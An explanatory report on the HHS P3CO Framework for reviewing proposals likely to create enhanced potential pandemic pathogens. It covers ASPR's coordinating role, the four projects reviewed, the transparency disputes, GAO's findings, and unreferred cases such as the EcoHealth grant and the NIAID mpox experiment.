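# The HHS P3CO Framework and ASPR's role in reviewing research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens

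## How HHS reviewed research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and what ASPR did

From December 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required an extra review before it would fund a small class of research proposals, those likely to involve a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent, to the point where it might cause a pandemic. HHS set out the rules in a six-page document, the HHS Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) Framework (the Framework). ASPR, the department's preparedness and response arm, coordinated the review group, which judged four projects before newer policies replaced the Framework.

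The funding at stake came from NIAID, the infectious disease institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH is part of HHS, so the department was in effect acting as a check on one of its own agencies.

### Bird flu, the funding pause and the road to the Framework

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism so that it gains a new trait or a stronger one. With pathogens, the usual aim is to learn how they infect, spread and cause disease, and to recognize dangerous changes if they later appear in nature. The dispute behind the Framework began with two studies, published in 2012, of H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people but passes poorly between them. The researchers altered the virus so that it could travel through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble the human one, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by GAO, the audit agency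 of the US Congress. Critics first worried that someone might turn the work into a weapon, and later also worried about an accidental release, according to the philosopher Nicholas Evans's *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018).

On February 21, 2013, just after a yearlong moratorium on the H5N1 work ended, Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, announced a first set of funding rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Releases Framework for Funding H5N1 Research* (2013). HHS applied them only to proposals expected to produce H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals by respiratory droplets. Reviewers had to consider the scientific and public health benefits, the risks, and the measures that could reduce those risks, according to Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013).

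In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed them. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of viable smallpox virus in a cold room. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) lists both among the incidents that renewed concern about laboratory safety, though neither involved gain-of-function research. That October, the government paused funding for gain-of-function research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 projects containing experiments that fell under the pause. Evans notes that some MERS studies soon resumed because their purpose was to develop an animal in which scientists could study the disease.

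The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used the pause to reconsider the whole field (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers to the government, did much of the work. The board commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and an ethics paper, and the National Academies held two symposia, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. It recommended a multidisciplinary review of that research before any funding decision. It also urged the government to find ways to oversee such work regardless of who paid for it, but under the Framework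 HHS reviewed only applications for its own funding.

On January 9, 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, OSTP issued *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, which turned the board's advice into instructions for agencies. The guidance was not binding and came with no additional funds, but agencies had a strong incentive to follow it, since adopting a review consistent with it would satisfy the conditions for lifting their own moratoriums. HHS adopted its review, the P3CO Framework, on December 19, 2017. The Framework ended the pause for HHS research and replaced the 2013 rules for H5N1, according to ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the new review but told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see it working before the moratorium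 ended.

### What counted as an enhanced PPP

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) depends on two definitions. One is of a potential pandemic pathogen (PPP), which had to be "likely highly transmissible" and "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in human populations". It also had to be "likely highly virulent" and "likely to cause significant morbidity and/or mortality in humans". A virus that spread easily but made few people seriously ill therefore did not qualify.

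An enhanced PPP (ePPP) was any PPP that resulted from enhancing a pathogen's "transmissibility and/or virulence". Under this wording, the starting pathogen did not have to be a PPP, as long as the altered one would be.

The framework did not count pathogens circulating in nature, or recovered from it, as ePPPs, whatever their pandemic potential. A laboratory could therefore work with an unaltered pandemic virus without triggering the review, though other rules might apply, such as those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. HHS also exempted both surveillance, including sampling and sequencing, and activities tied to developing and producing vaccines, such as making fast-growing strains, even when the work changed a PPP's transmissibility or virulence.

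Inglesby thought the surveillance exemption was a potentially serious weakness. A novel strain is equally dangerous whatever the reason for making it, and experts disagreed about whether ePPP projects were of much practical use to surveillance programs.

HHS and OSTP could also jointly remove a pathogen from the list if they decided, after consulting the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Justice, that new information about its risks or benefits had made the special review inappropriate.

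### From proposal to funding decision

A proposal was eligible for HHS review only if it was being considered for funding. Independent reviewers first had to find it scientifically sound. At NIH, this was done through the same peer review that every grant application goes through.

The funding agency then had to determine whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an ePPP. Any further review depended on this finding, because the department's reviewers could look only at what a funding agency sent them. HHS never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", and how NIH applied the phrase was long disputed.

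GAO found that NIAID made the determination in two stages. A program officer, who manages a set of grants, flagged proposals that might qualify, and a committee within the institute decided which to refer for department-level review. NIAID instructed staff in internal guidance to err on the side of inclusion. According to GAO's later report, the committee also identified options for the researchers, who could proceed to that review, change or remove the work that called for it, or submit a new proposal. If researchers revised their plans at this stage, the department might never review them. For experiments in NIH's own laboratories, the decision lay with the body that already screened in-house projects for dual use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results others could readily misuse. NIH did not write ePPP assessment into that body's duties until September 2022, almost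 five years after the Framework began.

Once NIAID referred a proposal, it had to supply the information that the department needed. All four referred projects arrived with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the agency's public record of the cases. The P3CO Review Group, a multidisciplinary panel, then evaluated both documents along with any other factors it thought relevant. HHS wanted ten disciplines at the table:

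- scientific research, biosafety and biosecurity
- the development and availability of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and the like)
- law and ethics
- public health preparedness and response, and public health policy
- biodefense and the select agent regulations

The review was also to include the funding agency's perspective. The chair could add non-voting members from elsewhere in HHS or other departments. HHS also listed seven experimental effects that warranted extra care.

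The group could find the research acceptable for HHS funding, unacceptable, or acceptable on certain conditions. Those conditions could require the researchers to modify certain experiments, or require them or the government to take particular steps to reduce risk. Possible conditions included a different experimental design, stricter containment, tests of whether existing drugs or vaccines worked against the altered pathogen, and an agreed way of communicating the results. The group could also make "other recommendations".

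The funding agency had to consider the Review Group's recommendation, but it made the decision itself and set the terms of the award. HHS officials told GAO that this was because the National Security Council had determined, while the 2017 guidance was being prepared, that only the funding agency had the legal authority to award funds and attach conditions to them. NIAID could therefore have funded a project that the Review Group had rejected, but it would have had to report the decision to HHS and OSTP. GAO checked the award documents for the two cases in which NIAID funded the work after a review, and found that the added terms, which included extra reporting requirements, matched the group's recommendations. The funding agency was also responsible for making sure the laboratories complied.

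### The eight criteria

The Review Group judged each proposal against eight criteria, which HHS took almost unchanged from the OSTP guidance:

1. Independent experts, inside or outside the agency, have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a potential future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question at less risk.
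5. The investigator and the institution have shown that they can and will do the work safely and securely, and they can respond quickly to accidents, lapses and security breaches.
6. The researchers will communicate the results responsibly, within the law and the terms of their funding.
7. The funding mechanism allows for risk management and for federal and institutional oversight as long as the research lasts.
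8. The research is ethically justifiable, in light of values such as non-maleficence, justice and scientific freedom.

If a proposal did not meet all eight criteria, the Framework called for a recommendation that the research was not acceptable for HHS funding. This rule was probably less rigid than it sounds, because the group could also propose changes that would make a project meet the criteria.

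The second criterion rules out pathogens that are not threatening enough, on the reasoning that only a plausible pandemic could justify the danger of the work. The NSABB's stricter 2016 version required a pathogen that might arise through natural processes. OSTP replaced that condition with a requirement for a "credible source". Evans points out that this change allowed research on threats that people might engineer.

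The fourth criterion drew the sharpest criticism. Evans argues that it excludes almost nothing, because in the life sciences a change of method usually changes the question. Suppose a team wants to know which mutations would let one flu strain spread between mammals. Safer experiments, such as studies of single viral proteins, may yield knowledge of equal value to public health, but they will not answer that question, so they do not count as alternatives. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, made a similar objection on the day the Framework came out. He told CIDRAP that "this criterion will always be satisfied" if the question is whether a specific natural strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, and that the answer is of little use because every strain in nature is different.

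The NSABB had used looser language in 2016, referring to alternatives that could provide "the same or very similar information". Evans would have kept something like it. He cites the risk-benefit assessment from the pause years, which found such research uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. Other methods could serve the remaining goals. One reply is that the third criterion already screens out experiments whose benefits do not justify their risks. Evans answers that a sound judgment of risk has to be comparative, because an experiment that meets this criterion may still be a worse choice than a safer one that achieves nearly as much.

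Five years after OSTP issued the guidance, the NSABB (2022) said in a draft of its findings that the department-level process was "generally appropriate as designed", but it judged the third and fourth principles, on risks and benefits, inconsistent with similar policies. It is harder to establish how the Review Group applied the criteria. HHS officials told GAO that the group took each criterion in turn and judged an institution's capacity by its past record on biosafety and biosecurity. HHS published no scoring method or threshold for acceptable risk.

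### ASPR's part in the review

Nothing in the Framework's text assigns the review to ASPR. It says only that "HHS" will convene the group, evaluate the research and develop recommendations. ASPR's role comes out in other documents. GAO described the Review Group in 2023 as one that ASPR coordinated, and its account draws on HHS's internal operating procedures. Under those procedures the chair of the group selected the members, and the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the head of ASPR, confirmed them. (ASPR was that official's office until July 2022, when HHS made it a stand-alone agency and renamed it the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response.)

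The chair also appears to have come from ASPR, though this is inferred from several sources. The Federalist's *Secretive Committee On Risky Virus Research Should Be More Open, Chair Says* (2022), an article in a partisan outlet, reports that a letter by House Republicans identified the chair as Chris Hassell. Official records are consistent with this. The agenda of a January 2020 meeting, NSABB (2020), lists David C. Hassell as presenting the Framework to the board, and the summary of another advisory panel's meeting that May, NBSB (2020), lists Chris Hassell under the Assistant Secretary's office. The Federalist also names Robert Kadlec as an earlier chair and quotes him as saying, "Frankly, we didn't have the scientific wherewithal."

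That remark does not fit easily with the chair's statement to GAO that the group consisted of HHS officials with appropriate technical expertise. CDC officials confirmed that key people from the Select Agent Program took part, so ASPR drew on staff from elsewhere in the department as well as its own. GAO could not determine whether the group had sufficient expertise, because HHS would not share enough information about its members.

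ASPR officials told GAO that, after the group made its recommendation, they might require a funding agency to notify ASPR if approved research produced unexpected results. ASPR also published the outcomes, and in January 2026 GAO still described it as the body that "coordinates department-level review" and posts information about the projects on its website. ASPR had no power to demand review of a proposal that NIAID had chosen not to refer, or to stop an award.

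The case for putting the review outside NIH goes back to OSTP's 2017 guidance, which encouraged but did not require agencies to place oversight in offices that do not report to the head of the component proposing to fund the research. The stated purpose was "lessening the potential for perceived internal conflicts of interest". An institute that has chosen a project as good science and wants to fund it is badly placed to judge whether the project is too dangerous. ASPR was outside NIH's chain of command. Its officials also told GAO that ASPR does not fund gain-of-function research and had funded no ePPP research as of December 2024, so it had no such grants of its own to defend.

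The review was only partly separate from the funding agency. HHS had asked for that agency's perspective within the Review Group, and the House Republicans complained in 2022 that one of the group's members came from NIAID. More important, ASPR controlled only the review itself. NIAID decided which proposals to send for review and what to do with the recommendations.

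## The four projects that were reviewed, and what stayed secret

Between 2018 and 2024, NIAID referred four projects to the P3CO Review Group. According to ASPR, the group accepted two with changes and turned down the ePPP work in the other two. ASPR's web page on the reviews is the fullest official account.

| Referred | Project | Review Group's finding | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | Acceptable with changes | Released funds in 2019 |
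| 2018 | Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released funds in 2019 |
| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | ePPP part not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest |
| 2024 | Title withheld | ePPP part not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

### Two approvals and two refusals

The two projects referred in 2018 were older than the Framework, having passed peer review in 2013 and received NIH money. Both fell under the funding pause of October 2014, and the awards then paid for other research. The Review Group concluded that no feasible, equally effective method would answer the same questions with less risk. It recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIAID wrote these changes into the terms of the awards. ASPR does not say what the changes were, though they included the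 extra reporting requirements that GAO found.

ASPR's account doesn't name the investigators. The New York Times' *Studies of Deadly Flu Virus, Once Banned, Are Set to Resume* identified the two teams as those of Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Kawaoka and Fouchier had led the ferret experiments that started the dispute. Rebecca Moritz, a biosafety specialist who worked with Kawaoka, told the newspaper that the Wisconsin project aimed to find the molecular changes that could enable the virus to cause a pandemic. Health officials could then watch for those changes in nature and begin to stockpile vaccines and antivirals.

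Official accounts of the 2019 case differ. ASPR reports that the Review Group found the ePPP part unacceptable as proposed and that NIAID recommended removing it. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had found the proposal acceptable with additional measures to reduce risk. NIH told GAO that it decided to fund the project after a later revision replaced the ePPP work with other methods. The two accounts may describe the same recommendation, since a project that is unacceptable "as proposed" might be acceptable with stricter safeguards, but the group refused the work only in ASPR's version. If GAO's version is right, the group turned down ePPP research only once in the Framework's history. HHS has not published the recommendation, so outsiders cannot check either account.

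The public knows least about the 2024 project. ASPR wrote in an earlier version of its page, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, that the project "consisted mainly of ePPP work", which may be why NIAID funded no part of it. ASPR does not identify the pathogen, the institution or the researchers, and explains that information about unfunded proposals is not made public.

### How the approvals came to light

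HHS told the Wisconsin team in October 2018 that its work was eligible for funding, and told the Dutch team the same in January 2019. It did not announce either decision. The journal *Science* first reported the decisions early in 2019, and federal officials then confirmed them to The New York Times, which published a story on March 1. By then NIAID had agreed to provide $605,206 for some of the Wisconsin research. NIH had not yet decided whether to fund the Dutch studies, and Fouchier expected an answer after an inspection of his laboratory that month.

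The newspaper asked HHS on two successive days why it had not announced the decisions, but officials did not explain. Spokeswomen for HHS and NIH pointed out that the government had announced the end of the moratorium in December 2017, but HHS had not approved any particular project by then. NIH also said it does not usually issue news releases about grants and lists them in RePORTER, its public database. The listings would have been little help to anyone looking for the approvals, since both awards dated from 2013.

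In a March 5 statement (NIH, 2019), NIH director Francis Collins confirmed that the group had reviewed two proposals and found them acceptable. He added that HHS intended to link to information about projects funded after such a review. HHS and NIH soon publicized the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to a *Science* article excerpted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

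ASPR's page now covers all four cases, but it gives little beyond their outcomes. It does not name the reviewers or include the risk-benefit analyses that accompanied the referrals. It gives no reasons for the two refusals, and its only reason for the two approvals is the general statement that there was no safer method.

### The critics' case

Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who had both questioned the Framework when it came out, responded in The Washington Post on February 27, 2019. They wrote that approving potentially dangerous research in secret "betrays the government's responsibility to inform and involve the ...". They also wanted governments to coordinate their rules, because viruses spread across borders. KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion* excerpts the piece.

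Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) made the argument at greater length a year later in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*. They accept that NIH keeps its reviews of ordinary grants private, because those grants compete for scarce money and a bad choice means that a better project goes unfunded. An experiment with an ePPP, however, could start an epidemic that no vaccine or drug would stop. They therefore argue that the public's interest in safety outweighs the researchers' interest in keeping their plans confidential, though the government could leave out details that would help a competitor.

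Their first demand was for the reviewers' names. NIH publishes the rosters of its peer review committees, but without a roster for the P3CO Review Group, outsiders could not check whether it included the ten required disciplines. They also wanted most of the experts to be free of institutional conflicts of interest, such as a job with the funding agency, its parent agency or a sister agency. The group almost certainly would not have met that standard, since its chair described it as made up of HHS officials.

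They also wanted the government to publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissenting views, before releasing any money. In *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research*, his slides for an NSABB meeting that January, Inglesby (2020) added that the public should have a chance to comment and that approval should require the signature of the NIH director or the HHS secretary. NIH rules already required the director's signature before researchers could deliberately give a microbe certain kinds of drug resistance, but it was unclear how senior an official had to approve an ePPP project. Inglesby also proposed that state public health authorities should have to agree, as Boston's had done before a high-containment laboratory could open there.

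Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted the government to be open about why it approved an experiment but careful about sharing what the experiment produced. Published genetic sequences could help others rebuild an enhanced pathogen in less secure laboratories, and journals often require authors to share their materials. The Framework called for "responsible" communication of results without defining it. Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted HHS to state its requirements, with a presumption against sharing the pathogens or the reagents needed to make them.

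In 2022 House Republicans made the same complaint in a letter to HHS. The letter's demands, as quoted by The Federalist, match passages of the 2020 article almost word for word. A biosafety specialist raised it too at an NSABB listening session that April, pointing out that safety practices vary widely between institutions. Without more openness, the specialist said, it was unclear how the Review Group could judge whether a laboratory could do the work safely.

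The missing benefit assessments matter too, because experts disagree on what the benefits are. For its 2026 report, GAO asked eight specialists about research of this general kind. Four said it had helped lead to vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, and four disagreed. HHS had to take a position on that question, at least implicitly, when it judged that the benefits of two flu projects justified their risks.

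### The reply from HHS and NIH

Collins defended the secrecy as a normal part of reviewing grants. HHS kept its reviews of specific proposals private, he wrote, "to preserve confidentiality and to allow for candid critique and discussion". HHS officials later told GAO that they did not want to compromise intellectual property by sharing details of how they assessed research before funding it. Anthony Fauci, then the director of NIAID, defended the approvals. He told The New York Times that everyone had asked for a system in which expert outsiders would vet the work, and said, "So we got a system," though those outsiders were HHS officials.

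HHS had a more serious reason for refusing to name the reviewers. Its officials told GAO that agency staff had faced threats to their personal safety because of their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. The chair of the Review Group said that confidentiality protected the members and the integrity of the process. HHS gave House Republicans some of the names in confidence, but it withheld them from GAO, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The House Republicans wrote that the chair had also acknowledged "the need for more transparency".

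HHS had asked the NSABB in January 2020 for advice on how to balance security with transparency in this field. The pandemic interrupted that work, according to the minutes of a February 2022 meeting (NSABB, 2022), and HHS then gave the board a broader task. NSABB's *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis* (2023), a French-language website's repost of the English report, supported each side in part. The board thought the group appeared to have the right expertise and that the process protected sensitive information and encouraged open discussion. It also found that the public would not trust the process without more transparency.

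### What the 2017 guidance asked for

In its 2017 guidance, OSTP asked that agencies' review mechanisms be transparent to the public about funded ePPP projects "to the maximum extent possible".

The guidance covers "funded" projects, and NIAID paid for no part of the 2024 project, so ASPR can withhold the proposal without departing from the guidance. Withholding refused proposals still deprives the public of useful information, because refusals would reveal more than approvals about how much risk HHS was willing to accept. The critics also want publication before any money is released, which is more than OSTP asked for.

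HHS's arguments justify withholding some information about the two projects that NIAID funded, but much less than it withheld. The threats are a good reason not to name the reviewers, but HHS could have listed their disciplines and home agencies without identifying anyone. Reviewers may speak more freely if their remarks stay private, but a summary of the group's conclusions would not expose those remarks. Protecting intellectual property is a weaker reason for secrecy once a project is funded, since NIH publishes a description of the award and expects the researchers to publish their results. HHS also disclosed the approvals only after journalists had found out about them.

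### GAO's two reports

GAO came to a similar view in January 2023. It compared the Framework with five elements of effective oversight that it had previously applied to fields such as nuclear safety, and found shortcomings in two of them, which concerned transparency and the test for referring proposals. GAO accepted that some of the information was sensitive. But it noted that HHS officials had told its auditors how the group judged an institution's capacity for safe work, and that NIH had described its own referral process in a 2021 letter to a senator, so HHS could have told the public as much.

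GAO therefore recommended that HHS work with its funding agencies to identify and share non-sensitive information about the review, including the group's composition and expertise and how it applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it was committed to increasing transparency and expected the NSABB's work to inform its next steps. In March 2025, HHS officials said they were still addressing the recommendation, according to GAO's status page. As of December 2025, HHS had not implemented it.

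In its 2026 report, GAO-26-107348, GAO looked beyond the Framework and examined how four HHS agencies (ASPR, NIH, CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) review the risks of all the pathogen research they fund or conduct, up to the point of award or approval. Its auditors read the agencies' policies and forms, interviewed officials, reviewed data on higher-risk projects from 2017 to 2024, and checked what government websites disclosed between July 2024 and January 2025. They compared what was public with federal internal control standards and GAO's own transparency element. GAO did not test whether the agencies followed their procedures, so the report is better evidence about disclosure than about the quality of the reviews.

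GAO cited ASPR's page on the four projects and the Federal Select Agent Program's yearly figures on restricted experiments approved and denied as examples of some useful information that HHS published. But GAO found that HHS had not published or regularly updated other key information about the outcomes of risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, or the number of higher-risk projects it supported.

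The agencies already had much of this information. In December 2024 HHS sent a White House adviser a report on its dual use research of concern, including the risks reviewers had identified and the measures to reduce them. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins covered by the policies on such research. FDA officials said they did not publish this kind of information because nothing required them to. ASPR and CDC officials, however, supported releasing general information, such as how many proposals their agencies had reviewed and how many they had rejected because of risk. CDC officials added that any release should take account of security and proprietary information.

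From June 2025, NIH expected the institutions it funds to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, which review work with altered genetic material, and it began publishing the committees' rosters. HHS had never published minutes or a roster for the P3CO Review Group.

GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of higher-risk projects, and keep this information up to date. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that the government had suspended all "dangerous gain-of-function research" under a May 2025 executive order. It also said it would ensure transparency about the research and its safeguards once a new policy was in place. That policy came out in July 2026, and NIH's director presented it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026) as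 part of a promise of "strong and transparent oversight". ASPR has said it will post information about research reviewed under the new policy on the same page as the four earlier cases.

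## Research that was never sent for review

The Review Group saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it. That it reviewed only four could mean that NIH funded very little ePPP research or that NIAID read the definition narrowly. GAO concluded in 2023 that HHS could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should. The most closely examined case is a coronavirus grant that NIAID checked against the rules more than once but never referred.

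### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, worked to prevent diseases from passing from wildlife to people. In May 2014 NIAID awarded it a grant, eventually worth about $3.7 million, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would emerge in humans. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The HHS Office of Inspector General traced what followed in an audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

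The Wuhan researchers built chimeras, which are viruses assembled from parts of different viruses. According to a staff report by the House Oversight Democrats, they attached spike proteins, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, to the backbone of a natural bat virus called WIV1.

In May 2016, during the funding pause, NIAID read EcoHealth's latest progress report and warned that the work might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the experiments were highly unlikely to have any pathogenic potential. It also offered to stop working with any chimera that grew better than certain benchmarks, or more efficiently in human airway cells, and to tell NIAID immediately. That July NIAID decided the pause did not apply, because it did not reasonably anticipate that the chimeras would be more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It required EcoHealth to stop and report if a chimera exceeded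 the growth benchmarks.

NIAID reviewed the grant again after the Framework came out, and in July 2018 it told EcoHealth that the chimera experiments did not need department-level review. But the terms for the grant's fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if any virus grew more than ten times (one log) as much as the natural strain. HHS might then have to review further work.

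It was coherent for NIAID to think a dangerous result unlikely and still want to hear about it if it happened. But the arrangement replaced a review before funding with a report after the experiment, and the report had to come from a laboratory in China through a nonprofit in New York.

### The late report and the missing notebooks

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth began it in NIH's online system that July but did not submit it until August 3, 2021, after NIH had asked for it. HHS policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but NIH took almost two years, even though it terminated, reinstated and suspended the same grant in 2020. EcoHealth disputes that the report was late, but the auditors found no evidence that it had fully uploaded the report in 2019.

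When NIH read the report, it concluded that a virus in the Wuhan experiments had passed the tenfold threshold and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the experiment showed enhanced growth. It also argued that NIH already knew about the experiment, because the results were a further analysis of one described in its fourth-year report. NIH compared the two reports and could not tell whether they described the same experiment. In November 2021, NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth passed on the request, but the Wuhan institute did not respond, and a senior NIH official acknowledged that the records might never arrive.

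The auditors agreed with NIH that an entry in an annual report is not immediate notification, but they also found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it. NIH used tenfold growth as a signal to take a second look at the research and its safety measures, though such growth does not by itself show that a virus is an ePPP. Because of the delay, the second look came two years late.

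The HHS Office of Inspector General did not assess the science, so its audit does not establish that NIAID should have referred the grant. The auditors recommended that NIH check whether NIAID's staff were following their instruction to "err on the side of inclusion". A later EcoHealth grant, for research on animal viruses in Southeast Asia, gives reason to doubt that they were. On April 30, 2020, NIAID staff noticed a reference to possible ePPPs in the application. They asked EcoHealth for details the next day, received a reply on May 5, and decided on May 7 that the work did not qualify. They never sent it to the institute's own review committee, although they noted that their decision might change and suggested a special condition. The final award required EcoHealth to stop work and notify NIAID if the experiments had certain outcomes. If the instruction was meant to put doubtful cases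 before the committee, staff probably should have sent it this one.

NIH agreed or generally agreed with the recommendations addressed to it. The government later barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding. The House Oversight Committee noted this when its Republican majority called for barring EcoHealth's president too.

NIH failed to keep track of risky coronavirus research in Wuhan, but the case does not show that this research caused COVID-19. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either of the disputed experiments was associated with the pandemic virus, though without the missing notebooks, no one outside the laboratory can fully check this.

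Another EcoHealth proposal fell outside the Framework, and the Review Group had no role, because the money would not have come from HHS. In 2018 EcoHealth and its collaborators asked DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to fund a project called DEFUSE. It included inserting a furin cleavage site, a feature that can help a virus enter cells, into a coronavirus. DARPA rejected the proposal. NIAID's Anthony Fauci later wrote in his diary that it "had stuff in it that could likely require P3CO oversight", according to *Featured Files* (2026), a collection of documents released by the office of Senator Rand Paul, one of Fauci's fiercest critics.

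### The mpox experiment inside NIAID

NIAID also runs its own laboratories, where it funds the research and employs the scientists. In 2022 one of those scientists, Bernard Moss, told *Science* that he planned to insert genes from a more lethal strain of mpox virus into a less deadly one to learn what makes the disease severe. The less deadly strain was also more transmissible, according to Axios (2024). Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation.

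HHS and NIH told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that nobody had "formally proposed" or "planned" the experiment. Minutes showed that NIH's biosafety committee had approved it on June 30, 2015, according to the House committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024). In a June 2024 interim report, the committee's Republican staff wrote that HHS acknowledged the approval only after the House committee threatened a subpoena. The staff accused the department of misleading Congress and wrote that they had lost trust in NIAID's ability to oversee its own research on such pathogens.

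An HHS spokesperson replied that the experiment "was never conducted, which the committee knows", and that HHS and NIH follow strict biosafety measures, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. But the staff report said HHS had produced no documents to support this. The committee also said NIH withdrew its approval only after the questions began.

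The approval came more than two years before the Framework existed, so NIAID did not evade a department-level review in 2015. The case is more useful for judging whether the later rules would have covered such an experiment. According to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*, the committee estimated that the resulting virus might kill 10 to 15 percent of the people it infected, but the work would still have fallen outside the regulatory definition because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential. That explanation is incomplete because the Framework's test also applied to the altered virus. But a virus that kills one in ten of the people it infects and spreads less readily than influenza might well have failed the requirement to be "highly transmissible".

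### What "reasonably anticipated" meant

GAO traced much of its doubt about referrals to the undefined phrase "reasonably anticipated". The Framework referred readers to the NSABB's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that these mostly restated the definition. One expert told GAO that some people could take "reasonably anticipated" to mean that an ePPP was more likely than not, and others that it was certain.

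Either reading would leave considerable risk unreviewed. Suppose ten unrelated projects each have a 10 percent chance of producing an ePPP. An official who asks whether that result is more likely than not would refer none of them, yet the chance that at least one produces an ePPP is about 65 percent. A test for rare but catastrophic outcomes needs a lower threshold, or one that falls as the possible harm rises.

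HHS and CDC staff told GAO that the wording of the criteria was open to interpretation and that more clarity would help, but NIH staff said the criteria were well defined. GAO pointed out that NIAID had nonetheless found it necessary to write its own guidance, and recommended that HHS work with the funding agencies to develop and document a standard.

### Why the NSABB wanted a wider test

A clearer standard of likelihood would not have helped with a pathogen that fell outside the definition. The NSABB argued in its 2023 report that the definition was too narrow, because looking for pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could cause reviewers to overlook other work that might lead to a pandemic. It proposed changing "highly" to "moderately or highly" for each property.

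Suppose researchers altered a respiratory virus to spread as easily as measles, and it killed one in every 500 people it infected. A reviewer might reasonably call that moderate virulence. Under the Framework, the virus would meet the test for transmissibility but not the one for virulence, so NIAID would not need to refer the project. Under the NSABB's wording, it would meet both tests. If the virus escaped and infected 100 million people, it would kill 200,000.

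High virulence with moderate transmissibility gives the same result, and the mpox proposal may have been a real example. Neither version put numbers on "moderately" or "highly", so the change would have moved the threshold but left it imprecise.

The board's January 2023 draft called for removing some of the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023). The draft also recommended extending the rules to privately funded work, watching for ePPPs throughout a project, and ensuring equivalent oversight of research funded at foreign institutions. The last two recommendations address the problems with the EcoHealth grant, where the worrying result appeared years after the award and in a laboratory abroad.

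### The argument over scope

Many virologists have opposed a wide definition, and their best argument is that it would cover a lot of ordinary work. Many common viruses spread moderately well and make some people seriously ill. Researchers routinely alter such viruses to learn how they evade immunity or resist drugs, and they often cannot predict whether a change will make a virus grow better or worse. If each of these projects needed a department-level review, scientists could lose months, and some would probably avoid the subject. The delay would do the most harm in an outbreak, when health officials need to know quickly what a new mutation does.

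Virologists see the most to lose in surveillance and vaccine work. Sequencing a virus from a bat or a chicken reveals little about the danger to people unless someone tests what its genes do, and vaccine makers need strains that grow quickly. NIH itself considered the risk of not doing ePPP research, and so being unprepared for the next pandemic, to be high as well. In October 2026, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers called at odds with the program's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Virologists fear this kind of loss from review too, though a ban goes much further.

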